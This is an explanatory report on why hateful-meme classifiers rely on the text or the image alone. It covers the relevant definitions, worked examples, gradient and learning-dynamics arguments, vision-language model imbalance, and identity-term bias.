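# Unimodal shortcuts in hateful-meme classifiers: why models judge by text or image alone, how this is tested, and what reduces it

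## What is a unimodal shortcut in a hateful-meme classifier?

An internet meme is usually a picture with a short text over it, and the two often mean something together that neither means alone. The sentence "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a photograph of roses but an insult over a photograph of a skunk, although neither the sentence nor the skunk photograph is insulting by itself. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a problem in content moderation. Some hate speech works the same way, so software that evaluates the text and the picture separately misses it.

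A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, here "hateful" and "not hateful". Developers train it by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a meme has two, image and text. A meme's joint meaning is what the image and text convey together but neither conveys alone. A unimodal shortcut is a rule that predicts the labels in the training data from one modality but fails when the label depends on both. For example, a classifier follows such a rule if it flags every meme containing a certain word, whatever the picture. It may do so even if its developers gave it both the text and the image, because training doesn't require a model to use all of its input.

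Developers can combine a meme's text and image late or early. In late fusion, one model scores the text, another scores the image, and the system merges the two scores. In early fusion, a single model combines features of the text and image before classifying the meme. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), which announced the 10,000-meme dataset built by Kiela and colleagues, described late fusion as easier to build but less effective on complex content. Vision-language models, a newer type, are large pretrained models that take images and text as input and produce text. A user can ask one whether a meme is hateful without first training it on memes.

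Studies in this field often report two performance measures, AUROC and macro-F1. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful item above a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. F1 is calculated for each class and combines precision (how many of the items put in the class belong there) with recall (how many of the class's items the model found). Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

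### What counts as hate speech

The skunk meme is mean, but it is not hate speech. For the Hateful Memes dataset, Kiela and colleagues defined hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on a protected characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or illness. An attack means violent or dehumanizing speech (such as comparing people to animals), a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts as hate speech.

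The definition allows attacks on a person, famous or not, if they have nothing to do with a protected characteristic. It also allows attacks on a group that perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, but equating that organisation with everyone of some ethnicity counts as hateful. A classifier therefore needs some knowledge of the world to apply the definition. People find it hard to apply too, and the trained annotators reached only moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give).

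Facebook AI wrote that this definition mirrored the company's rules. It no longer fully matches them, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, rewrote the rules in January 2025. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, reported that the new rules expressly permit allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Fortune (2025) reported the same change and added that Meta still prohibits other slurs and some harmful stereotypes. The dataset's labels follow the 2020 definition, so a classifier that reproduced all of them would still misclassify some posts under Facebook's current rules.

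### The three-label code

One label per meme does not show where the hate comes from. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each item in its benchmark separate labels for the text alone, the image alone and the pair. The labels, written in that order with 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful, form a three-digit code with eight possible patterns. The skunk meme would be 001 if it were hateful instead of rude. The table below uses rudeness in place of hate. Its last two columns show whether a correct judgment of the text alone, or of the image alone, would also be correct for the pair.

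| Code | Text | Image | The pair | From text alone | From image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | "love the way you smell today" | roses | a compliment | right | right |
| 001 | "love the way you smell today" | a skunk | an insult | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | "you smell awful" | a ripe cheese | a joke about cheese | wrong | right |
| 101 | "you smell awful" | a sunset | an insult | right | wrong |
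| 010 | "please stop sharing this" | a drawing that mocks a colleague | an objection to the drawing | right | wrong |
| 011 | "see you on Monday" | the same drawing | mockery | wrong | right |
| 110 | "only an idiot would laugh at this" | the same drawing | a defence of the colleague | wrong | wrong |
| 111 | "you smell awful" | the same drawing | mockery with an insult added | right | right |

In each code, the first two digits show whether the text and the image are rude on their own (1) or not (0), and the third shows whether the whole meme is hateful. A text-only rule fails on 001, 011, 100 and 110. An image-only rule fails on 001, 010, 101 and 110. A rule that flags a meme whenever either part is rude gets 011 and 101 right but fails on 001, 010, 100 and 110. Sun and colleagues call 001 and 110 the hard patterns because the text and the image are both misleading on their own.

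A text-only rule fails on half the patterns, but its overall score depends on how common those patterns are. With the proportions in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, a model that judged the text perfectly but never saw the images would label 71.5% of the pairs correctly. A model can therefore ignore the images and still have a fairly high average score. The proportions reflect how the researchers assembled the set, partly with machine-written captions, and do not estimate what circulates online.

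The code records how people judge the parts of a meme, so it can't show what a classifier has learned from them. Kiela and colleagues worried that words like "black" or "white" might happen to correlate with hate in the training data. A text-only classifier that had learned such a correlation could label a 001 meme correctly for a bad reason. One correct label therefore proves little until the same classifier is also tested on a benign confounder, a minimally changed copy of the meme that is no longer hateful, such as the same sentence over a picture of roses.

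### One modality, a sum of two, or a joint reading

A model that uses only the text gives "love the way you smell today" the same score over every picture. That is the simplest case. An additive model uses both inputs but never lets one affect the reading of the other. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, write its score for a text t and an image v as

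f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

where f_T depends on the text alone and f_V on the image alone. Late fusion by averaging two scores is a model of this type. A picture adds the same amount to the total whatever words stand over it. If no such split exists, the model is interactive: how far a sentence counts towards hate depends on the picture underneath.

An additive model, which scores the text and image separately and sums the scores, can classify some memes correctly even when their meaning depends on the combination. Suppose "love the way you smell today" scores 1, "skunks have a very particular smell" scores 0, a skunk scores 1, roses score 0, and the system flags any total above 1.5. It correctly flags "love the way you smell today" over a skunk, which totals 2. It also correctly passes the same sentence over roses and the remark about skunks over a skunk, which total 1 each. But a real classifier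 that raised the score for the name of a religion and for a picture of people in religious dress could flag a holiday greeting that contained both.

Adding a fourth meme to another of Kiela and colleagues' examples produces a set that no additive model can classify correctly. "Look how many people love you" is unkind over a lone tumbleweed and kind over a crowd. "Look how many people hate you" is harmless over the tumbleweed, since nobody is there, and unkind over the crowd. An additive model would have to score both unkind pairs above its threshold and both harmless pairs below it, so the unkind scores would add up to more than twice the threshold and the harmless scores to less. But the two totals must be equal, because the unkind pairs contain the same two sentences and the same two pictures as the harmless pairs.

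Kiela and colleagues wrote that a model needs multimodal reasoning to correctly classify a meme and its two harmless variants, one with a new image and one with new text. The arithmetic in the skunk example shows only that these three memes force a model to use both inputs. Forcing the inputs to interact takes a crossed set of four memes.

A model designed to read text and image jointly does not necessarily do so. Hessel and Lee studied seven classification tasks built from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit posts. They replaced the predictions of trained models with those of the closest additive approximation, which sums separate scores for the text and the image. In many cases performance fell little or not at all, which means the models' accuracy came mostly from these separate contributions.

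### Shortcut learning and the precedent of visual question answering

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

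An ordinary test does not catch a unimodal shortcut, because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test items, so an accidental pattern in one part also appears in the other. Shortcuts differ from overfitting in this respect, since an overfitted rule fails on new items from the same source, while a shortcut works on those items and fails when the source or the arrangement changes.

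Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs, provided an earlier example of unimodal shortcuts. In the task's best-known dataset, a model could guess many answers from the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and that "yes" was correct for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, that wasn't there. A model that received only the question reached 48% accuracy. Three models that also received the photograph reached 54% to 60%, about 6 to 12 points higher.

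Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, then re-sorted the questions so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. The accuracy of the best existing model they tried dropped from 61% to 34%. It dropped because the habits learned from the questions no longer worked, not because the photographs were harder.

Current models can still answer many image-benchmark questions from the text alone. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models the text of 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks, without the images, and discarded 40.7% of the items as answerable that way. *TopoPerception* (2025) distinguishes shortcuts that rely on learned co-occurrence from those where the wording already contains enough to answer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) measured something close to the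 first kind by training a text-only model on the benchmarks' own questions. The model gained 17.9 points on a set of spatial questions written from templates. The same training made little difference on MMMU, a knowledge-heavy exam benchmark, but GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the image, mostly, it seems, from what it already knew.

A fine-tuned meme classifier can learn that a word predicts hate in one dataset, while a vision-language model that has never seen the dataset can still judge a meme by whether its text alone sounds hostile or friendly. A carefully designed test can prevent most of these shortcuts. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts when it was not given the images or video.

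### What the two errors cost

In moderation, a shortcut can lead a classifier to remove harmless posts by or about a group, or to leave up hate built from harmless parts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services on text alone in *Lost in Moderation* and found both mistakes. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate. They flagged too much counter-speech and too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed implicit hate that used coded language.

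Wrongful removal can silence the people the rules are meant to protect. In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a traditional beaded belt, called a wampum belt, on Facebook. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*, the belt referred to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for First Nations children. Meta removed the post as hate speech and later called the removal an error. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions on appeal, found that the post was meant to raise awareness of historic crimes.

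*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports similar complaints from Meta employees, who told the Guardian that the company's AI systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more violations. Its statement gave no separate figure for memes.

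The opposite mistake appears in the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*. In April 2023, a Facebook user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a pun about curtains. Together, the picture and pun expressed a wish for transgender people to die. Human reviewers saw the post and left it up, so the failure was partly human. The Board faulted Meta's internal guidance on how text and image can combine to represent a group.

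Meta has since come to depend more on its users to find such posts. The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* quotes the company as relying more on user reports than on proactive detection for hateful conduct. Users reported the Polish post 12 times, and Meta's automated systems closed 10 of those reports without sending them to a person.

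## Why does training settle on one modality?

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The loss doesn't depend on how the model reached those predictions, so if the text alone predicts most of the labels, the model can lower the loss substantially without using the image.

Some datasets make it very easy for a model to rely on one modality. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets for intent detection, the task of using words, voice and video to work out what a speaker wants. More than 90% of the items needed the text, alone or with another input. Mistral-7B, a language model given only the text, beat most of the multimodal systems, by about 9% on one dataset and 4% on the other.

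A classifier can rely mainly on text even when text is a weak predictor. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that text-only classifiers did better than image-only ones on the Hateful Memes dataset, but the best unimodal baseline reached a macro-F1 of only 0.53, compared with 0.80 for a multimodal reasoning model.

### How much a text rule leaves to learn

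Suppose a toy set has 100 memes, half of them hateful. A text rule, such as flagging certain words, classifies 80 correctly, and a joint rule that combines text and image classifies all 100 correctly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. An untrained model that gives every meme a 50% chance of being hateful has a loss of 0.69 per meme, or 69.3 in total. With the text rule alone, the model minimizes its loss by assigning 80% probability to the rule's answer. Its loss is then 0.22 on each of the 80 memes the rule gets right and 1.61 on each of the 20 it gets wrong, or 50.0 in total.

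Most of the loss therefore remains. To see how strongly it would push the model toward the joint rule, suppose the model already had a feature equal to +1 for every hateful meme and −1 for every harmless one. The strength of training's push on this feature is the distance between the predicted probability and the label, summed over all the memes.

| State of the model | Memes right | Total loss | Push towards the joint rule |
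|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 50% on every meme | chance | 69.3 | 50 |
| Text rule, trusted at 80% | 80 | 50.0 | 32 |
| Text rule plus 20 memorised exceptions, 95% sure of every label | 100 | 5.1 | 5 |

After a network learns the text rule, almost two thirds of the push towards the joint rule remains. A large network can remove most of that by memorising the 20 exceptions one by one, for instance from an unusual word in each. Learning the joint rule would then reduce the loss very little. The network can't memorise the exceptions from text alone if the same sentence occurs with both labels, as it does when the training set includes image confounders.

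The toy set also shows that label counts alone do not explain the preference for text. At the start, the text feature gets a push of 30, because the 20 exceptions count against it. The joint feature would get 50 if the network already had it, so the network would learn to use it first. In practice, the network has to build the joint feature from the sentence and the picture. A combination such as a remark about smell over a picture of a skunk may occur only once in the training data, while a word that predicts the label can occur hundreds of times.

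### One error signal for both encoders

An encoder is the part of a network that turns one kind of input into features. In the simplest late fusion, the text encoder and the image encoder each produce a score, called a logit, and the model adds them:

z = z_T + z_V

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the meme is hateful, y is the label (1 or 0) and L is the loss. Differentiating L by p gives (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and differentiating p by z gives p(1 − p). Their product is p − y. By the chain rule, the gradients for the encoders' parameters θ_T and θ_V are

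∂L/∂θ_T = (p − y) · ∂z_T/∂θ_T

∂L/∂θ_V = (p − y) · ∂z_V/∂θ_V

Training updates the text and image encoders by gradient descent, and both gradients contain the factor p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. For a given label, this factor depends only on the total score. Once the text encoder has brought p close to y, the image encoder therefore receives almost no gradient, even if it has learned nothing.

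The next table follows one hateful meme for a few training steps. It assumes that each step raises the text score by 2 times the error and the image score by 0.5 times the error, so the text score rises four times as fast. The last column gives the error for the same image encoder trained without the text.

| Step | Text score | Image score | Predicted probability | Error, 1 − p | Error if trained on the image alone |
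|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

By the fourth step, the image encoder gets less than a third of the signal it would get if trained alone. This does no harm on the meme in the table, which the model already classifies correctly. But it causes errors later on a meme with misleading text, which requires image features the model never finished learning.

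In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) derived this result for any number of classes. Their model concatenates the features of two encoders and passes them to one linear layer, which is equivalent to adding one set of scores from each encoder. They then trained a joint network on VGGSound, a collection of video clips labelled by sound, and it classified the clips better than a sound-only or image-only network. But when they froze each of its encoders and trained a new classifier on top, both encoders did worse than the same encoders trained alone, and the visual one lost more.

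The type of fusion affects how far an encoder falls behind. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) ran the same kind of check on UCF101, a dataset of human action videos. The encoder for optical flow, the motion between frames, reached 48.1% accuracy after training with a linear fusion layer and 7.7% with attention-based fusion. The encoder for the video frames stayed near 75% in both cases.

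A model that only adds a text score and an image score could not learn the crossed set of tumbleweed and crowd memes, even if both encoders trained perfectly. More complex fusion removes that limit, but in any network trained with this loss, the gradient on every parameter is still p − y times that parameter's effect on the score. As p − y approaches zero, the gradients therefore shrink for the layers that could combine text and image as well as for the image encoder.

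### Overfitting at different speeds

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that a network given video and sound often does worse than one given only video, even though it could learn to ignore the sound by multiplying the sound features by zero. They trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a set of 260,000 videos. Accuracy was 72.6% with video frames alone, 71.4% with frames and sound, and 70.0% with frames, sound and optical flow.

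The joint networks nearly always fitted the training clips better, so the problem was overfitting. Wang and colleagues measured it as the growth in the gap between validation loss (the loss on held-out clips) and training loss, divided by the fall in validation loss over the same period. If training loss falls by 0.5 while validation loss falls by 0.1, the gap grows by 0.4 and the ratio is 4. Sound overfitted fastest and video slowest, so no single training schedule suited both. Stopping early left video undertrained. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised accuracy only 0.3 points above video alone, and pretraining didn't help. The paper's remedy, gradient blending, gives each modality's loss a different weight.

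Here the weaker modality contributes patterns that hold only in the training set, whereas in the gradient derivation the weaker encoder learns too little. Wang and colleagues also exclude tasks that no single modality can solve, which include classifying the memes of most interest to this report.

In an extreme case, joint training leaves the encoders for all modalities weak. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) split a synthetic version of the ImageNet photograph collection into three modalities with very unequal amounts of data. The encoder for the strongest modality reached 74.4% accuracy when trained alone but only 2.6% inside a late-fusion network, where the other two encoders did little better. The paper attributes this to the network as a whole reaching zero training loss before any encoder had learned useful features.

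### Greedy learning

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed the greedy learner hypothesis, which holds that a multimodal network comes to rely on whichever modality it can learn from fastest and then fails to learn the others. Their networks had one branch per modality, with connections between the branches at several layers. To measure how much a branch depended on the other modality, they replaced the information from the other branch with its average and recorded the relative loss of accuracy, which they call the conditional utilisation rate.

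A network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images relied almost entirely on the depth images. Its colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, while its depth branch lost 1% without the colour information.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a unimodal shortcut. Each training example paired a grey image of a handwritten digit with a second image whose colour almost perfectly predicted the digit. In the test examples, colour and digit were only weakly related. A network trained on the grey images alone identified 99% of the test digits correctly, while one trained on both images identified 45%. The digit's shape would have been enough to identify it, but the network learned to use colour more quickly.

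Experiments by Wu and colleagues are good evidence that differences in learning speed contribute to this reliance on one modality, at least in small networks trained from scratch. The researchers gave some networks two identical copies of one input. Many of these networks still relied more on one copy, but the preferred copy varied between runs, so the preferences averaged out. With two different inputs, the runs tended to favour the same one. When they changed training so that the slower branch could catch up, accuracy on the coloured digits rose from 45% to 91%.

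### Modality competition

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that something similar happens in a simplified network. Their data have K classes and two modalities, and each class has its own feature in each modality, mixed with weaker features of other classes and with noise. The class feature is too weak to identify the class in a small share of examples, μ_1 for the first modality and μ_2 for the second. They call the modality insufficient in those examples. The network has a one-layer encoder for each modality, adds the encoders' outputs and starts from small random weights.

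A network trained on modality 1 alone reaches zero training error and a test error of about μ_1, so it fails only where the modality is insufficient. The joint network also reaches zero training error. But for each class, usually only one encoder learns its feature, and the joint test error comes out at about

p_1 μ_1 + p_2 μ_2

where p_1 and p_2 are the chances that each modality wins. Suppose text is insufficient for 5% of examples and images for 15%, and text wins 80% of the time. The joint network then errs on about 7%, more than the text-only network. A network that used both modalities fully would fail only where both were insufficient, which is under 1% if the two are independent.

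The modality that training settles on depends on a small initial advantage. While a feature is weak, its growth rate is proportional to the square of its strength, or to a higher power. If two features start at 0.012 and 0.010 and grow in proportion to their squares, the second reaches only 0.057 by the time the first reaches 1. By then the stronger feature has begun to lower the loss, which shrinks the error that drives both features' growth, so the weaker one stays near its starting point. Training usually settles on the stronger modality, but lucky starting weights can favor the weaker one.

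The theorem guarantees only that a losing encoder, used alone, errs on at least a fraction 1/K of examples, where K is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues describe this as almost random guessing, but with 100 classes, random guessing errs 99% of the time, while the bound guarantees an error rate of only at least 1%. They did see severe failures in an experiment on classifying items from pictures and text, where the jointly trained image encoder scored zero on some classes.

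### The unimodal phase in deep linear networks

Linear networks stack layers of weights with no nonlinear step in between, so their training can be solved almost exactly. The simplest late-fusion case has one text signal and one image signal, each of unit variance, and each passes through two weights in a row. Let u_T and u_V be the products of the two weights on each path. Let c_T and c_V be the correlations of the two signals with the label, and r their correlation with each other. Training on squared error gives

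growth of u_V ∝ u_V · (c_V − u_V − r u_T)

and the same with T and V exchanged. A path with tiny weights grows slowly because its growth is proportional to its own size. If both start equally small and c_T is larger, the text path takes off first and rises to c_T while the image path is still close to zero. This period is the unimodal phase. After it, the image path grows at a rate set by c_V − r c_T, which is what the image adds once the text has explained its share. The ratio of the two learning times is

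t_V / t_T = 1 + (c_T − c_V) / (c_V − r c_T)

With c_T = 0.6, c_V = 0.4 and uncorrelated signals, the network needs 1.5 times as much training to learn the image as to learn the text. If the signals are correlated at r = 0.5, it needs 3 times as much. Redundancy between the modalities therefore prolongs the phase in which the network relies on text alone, even though the image still adds useful information.

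In a deep linear network, the unimodal phase lasts longer when the modalities meet in a later layer. If they meet in the first layer, they share all the weights above it, and the network learns them together. The bias can also become permanent if a network has more parameters than it needs, because it may fit every training example during the unimodal phase and leave no error to train the image path.

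### Do the proofs cover pretrained classifiers?

Developers usually build meme classifiers by taking encoders already trained on millions of texts or images and training them further on memes, which is called fine-tuning.

| Result | What it assumes | Does this hold for a fine-tuned meme classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error factor | Cross-entropy loss; separate encoders whose scores add up | The factor p − y holds. The clean split into a text part and an image part fails if the features interact |
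| Modality competition | Small random starting weights; one-layer encoders; a large number of classes; one modality usually enough | Mostly not. The encoders start with useful features, there are two classes, and some memes need both modalities |
| Unimodal phase | Linear layers; small starting weights | Not as a proof. Only newly added layers start from small random weights, and the network is nonlinear |

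Huang and colleagues say their theory does not cover pretrained encoders, and suggest that pretraining helps because it supplies good features for every modality. One comparison by Wu and colleagues, on hand gestures, fits that view. Two modalities beat the best single one by 2.2 points when training began from scratch, and by 4.2 points when it began from a network pretrained on Kinetics. The theory of unimodal phases also does not cover meaning that depends on text and image together, because it describes linear networks, which only add the contributions of each modality.

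The imbalance still appears when the encoders are pretrained. In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Hateful Memes using features from a pretrained image encoder, ViT, and a pretrained text encoder, BERT. The loss of the text part fell faster than the loss of the image part, and removing the text from test memes reduced accuracy more than removing the image. The image dominated on food photographs with accompanying text, and neither modality dominated on film posters with plot summaries. So the preference for text comes from the task and not from a general advantage of words.

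Pretraining may also create an imbalance between modalities. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) describes one such case.

In the experiment, joint training on sound and video began from 25 starting points that differed in how long each encoder had trained alone. With some starting points, sound dominated from the first step. As the video encoder's training was lengthened, joint information rose from 0.27 to 0.30 on the paper's measure, then fell to 0.28.

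Contrastive pretraining teaches two encoders to give matching features to matching pairs, but it can miss information that depends on both modalities together. On synthetic data in *SynCo* (2026), it scored 100% on labels that either modality could predict, but only 50%, which is chance, on labels that needed both. Extra training within each modality didn't improve the 50% score. Using good encoders therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will capture the joint meaning of image and text.

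### Starved or memorised?

The gradient account predicts that the network learns little from memes with joint meaning because the text rule leaves little gradient to learn from. *SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic data in which some examples could be solved from one particular modality, some from either, and some only from both together. In the last kind, the label was 1 when exactly one of two signals was on, so neither signal alone helped predict the label.

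These joint examples produced larger gradients than the others did, and the gradients from the different kinds of example did not conflict. The network's training loss on the joint examples fell to zero, but its accuracy on new joint examples was 50.1%, compared with 94.4% overall. It had memorised the few joint examples it saw in training, much as the model trained on the toy set memorised its 20 exceptions.

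Researchers disagree about how much balance between modalities matters. *MSCR* (2026) argues that imbalance suppresses the discovery of joint information, while Kontras and colleagues point out that methods for restoring balance have brought only limited gains on examples that need both inputs. Starvation explains why an image encoder is weak, but a model with a strong image encoder may still not have learned a rule that combines image and text. Both faults can occur in the same model. The synthetic result is more direct evidence about joint meaning, though it comes from a far simpler task than classifying memes.

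Memes that need both modalities are not rare in Hateful Memes. Kontras and colleagues found that every unimodal model they trained misclassified the same 26.5% of the test items, compared with 12.7% in a sarcasm dataset and 11.6% in a humour dataset. Some of those memes may be mislabelled or difficult for other reasons, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many need both modalities.

### Vision-language models

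*Modal Aphasia* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "modality imbalance." In classifiers, it means that one modality outperforms the others during joint training. In large vision-language models, it means that the model relies too much on the text it receives and too little on the image. The causes overlap only in part, because most large vision-language models start as language models. *When Language Overrules* (2025) notes that developers typically combine a language model trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with an image encoder trained on much less data.

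*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, tested whether the order of training matters. The researchers trained models on a total of one trillion tokens and varied how many text-only tokens came before images were added, from none to 800 billion. The later images were added, the worse the models did on most visual tasks. This comparison is flawed because models trained longer on text alone were also trained on fewer images.

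A further experiment removed the flaw by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text-only phase. Models with a longer text-only phase gave less attention to the image, and their image-specific layers were less active. The paper calls this "vision laziness". It resembles the unimodal phase, except that text has a head start of hundreds of billions of tokens in addition to being learned faster.

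Ordinary training after that point may not close the gap. *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that the performance gap between text-centred and image-centred tasks widens during standard training. *MaLoRA* (2025) traces part of the problem to the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each piece of input gets using internal vectors called keys. The keys for images fall outside the language model's usual range, which distorts the weights.

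### Causes particular to memes

A meme's text is short, and one word can carry much of the evidence. A word also looks the same each time it appears, while two photographs of a skunk share hardly any pixel values. A text encoder can therefore learn keywords quickly, including group names that are not hateful in themselves. Depending on text becomes a problem when the software that reads it off the picture fails, as it sometimes does. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* that existing detectors get worse when this happens.

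Image encoders may also contribute to the preference for text, because many were trained on ordinary photographs, while memes often contain drawings, screenshots or edited pictures. This mismatch may matter more for memes collected online than for the Hateful Memes dataset. *ICYM2I* (2025) notes that Hateful Memes combines text from real memes with stock images from Getty. Its pictures are therefore close to the encoders' training data, so the mismatch can't explain much of the preference for text on that dataset.

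Missing knowledge can cause the same errors as a unimodal shortcut. Suppose a classifier labels "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk as a compliment. It may have used only the text, which is a shortcut, or it may have recognised the skunk but had no information about how skunks smell. Training that balances the modalities could help with the shortcut, but it can't supply a fact missing from the data.

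One way to separate missing knowledge from a failure to apply it is to ask a vision-language model what the animal in the meme is known for. If the model can't answer correctly, the meme doesn't test whether it combines text and image. If it answers correctly but still classifies the meme as harmless, it failed to apply the knowledge. The two faults also reinforce each other during training, because a network that lacks the relevant fact can't build the joint feature and can lower its loss only by using a text-only rule or memorising examples.

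Adding knowledge helps somewhat. *Demystifying Hateful Content*, a 2025 paper on explainable detection, gave classifiers a large multimodal model's written interpretation of each meme, and AUROC rose by 2.54 and 2.99 points over classifiers trained on the memes alone. But a written interpretation also turns the picture into text, so a classifier that relies on text could gain from it without getting any better at using images.

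## How do stereotypes about groups become hate cues?

Group names are among the keywords that a text encoder learns quickly. An identity cue is a word or visual feature that marks a group, such as "Islamic" or a headscarf, and is not itself hateful. A classifier can learn to treat the cue as evidence of hate when it appears more often in hateful training examples than in harmless ones. For example, a toy training set might contain 1,000 memes, 75 of which name a certain religion.

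| | Hateful | Harmless | Share that is hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes that name the religion | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Memes that do not | 340 | 585 | 37% |
| All memes | 400 | 600 | 40% |

If a classifier uses only the presence of the religion's name, its best estimate that a meme is hateful is 60/75, or 80%. The name occurs in 15% of the hateful memes and 2.5% of the harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds of hate by six. This estimate is correct for the training data but fails when the proportion of hateful memes changes. If only 1% of the posts on a platform are hateful and the name is as common within each class as before, fewer than 6% of the posts that contain the name are hateful, and a classifier that flags them all is wrong about 94% of the time.

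The imbalance comes partly from the definition of hate speech. An attack must concern a protected characteristic, so a hateful meme nearly always refers to a group in its text or picture, while a harmless meme can be about anything. Data collection adds to the imbalance. Hate speech is rare in ordinary posts, so researchers look for it by keyword or on sites that have a lot of it, as Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*.

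### The precedent in text classifiers

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) described the problem in a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave very high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in 0.5% of all training comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation gives 19% for "muslim", 11% for "black" and 9% for "atheist", so the cue was much stronger for some groups than others.

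Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles containing identity words. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. The classifier flagged about 22% of the articles as hate speech.

Text classifiers make the same error with meme text. *SAFE-MEME*, a 2024 paper on structured reasoning, describes a fine-tuned text-only model that classified neutral or positive memes as hateful because they mentioned a group. The model over-predicted implicit hate, with a precision of 0.441.

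### Stereotypes that link a word to a picture

In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) looked for such biases in VisualBERT, a pretrained model that processes words and image regions together. They trained it on the Hateful Memes dataset and examined two memes that it flagged as hateful but the dataset labels harmless.

The first meme has the text "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker" and a picture that includes a woman. "Dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed strongly to the prediction, and both had high attention weights on the part of the picture showing the woman. "Dishwasher" is also a sexist term for a woman, and Hee and colleagues infer that the model had learned to treat the word together with a picture of a woman as a sign of hate. The second meme reads "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". "Islamic"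 pushed the prediction towards hate but had little attention weight on any part of the picture, so the bias was probably in the text alone.

These are individual examples, and the paper gives no rate for either error. The label of the first meme is also debatable, because "sandwich maker" over a picture of a woman can itself be a sexist joke. If it is one here, the model's prediction was correct. The rule that Hee and colleagues infer would still produce errors on other memes, such as a harmless joke about a woman whose dishwasher has flooded the kitchen.

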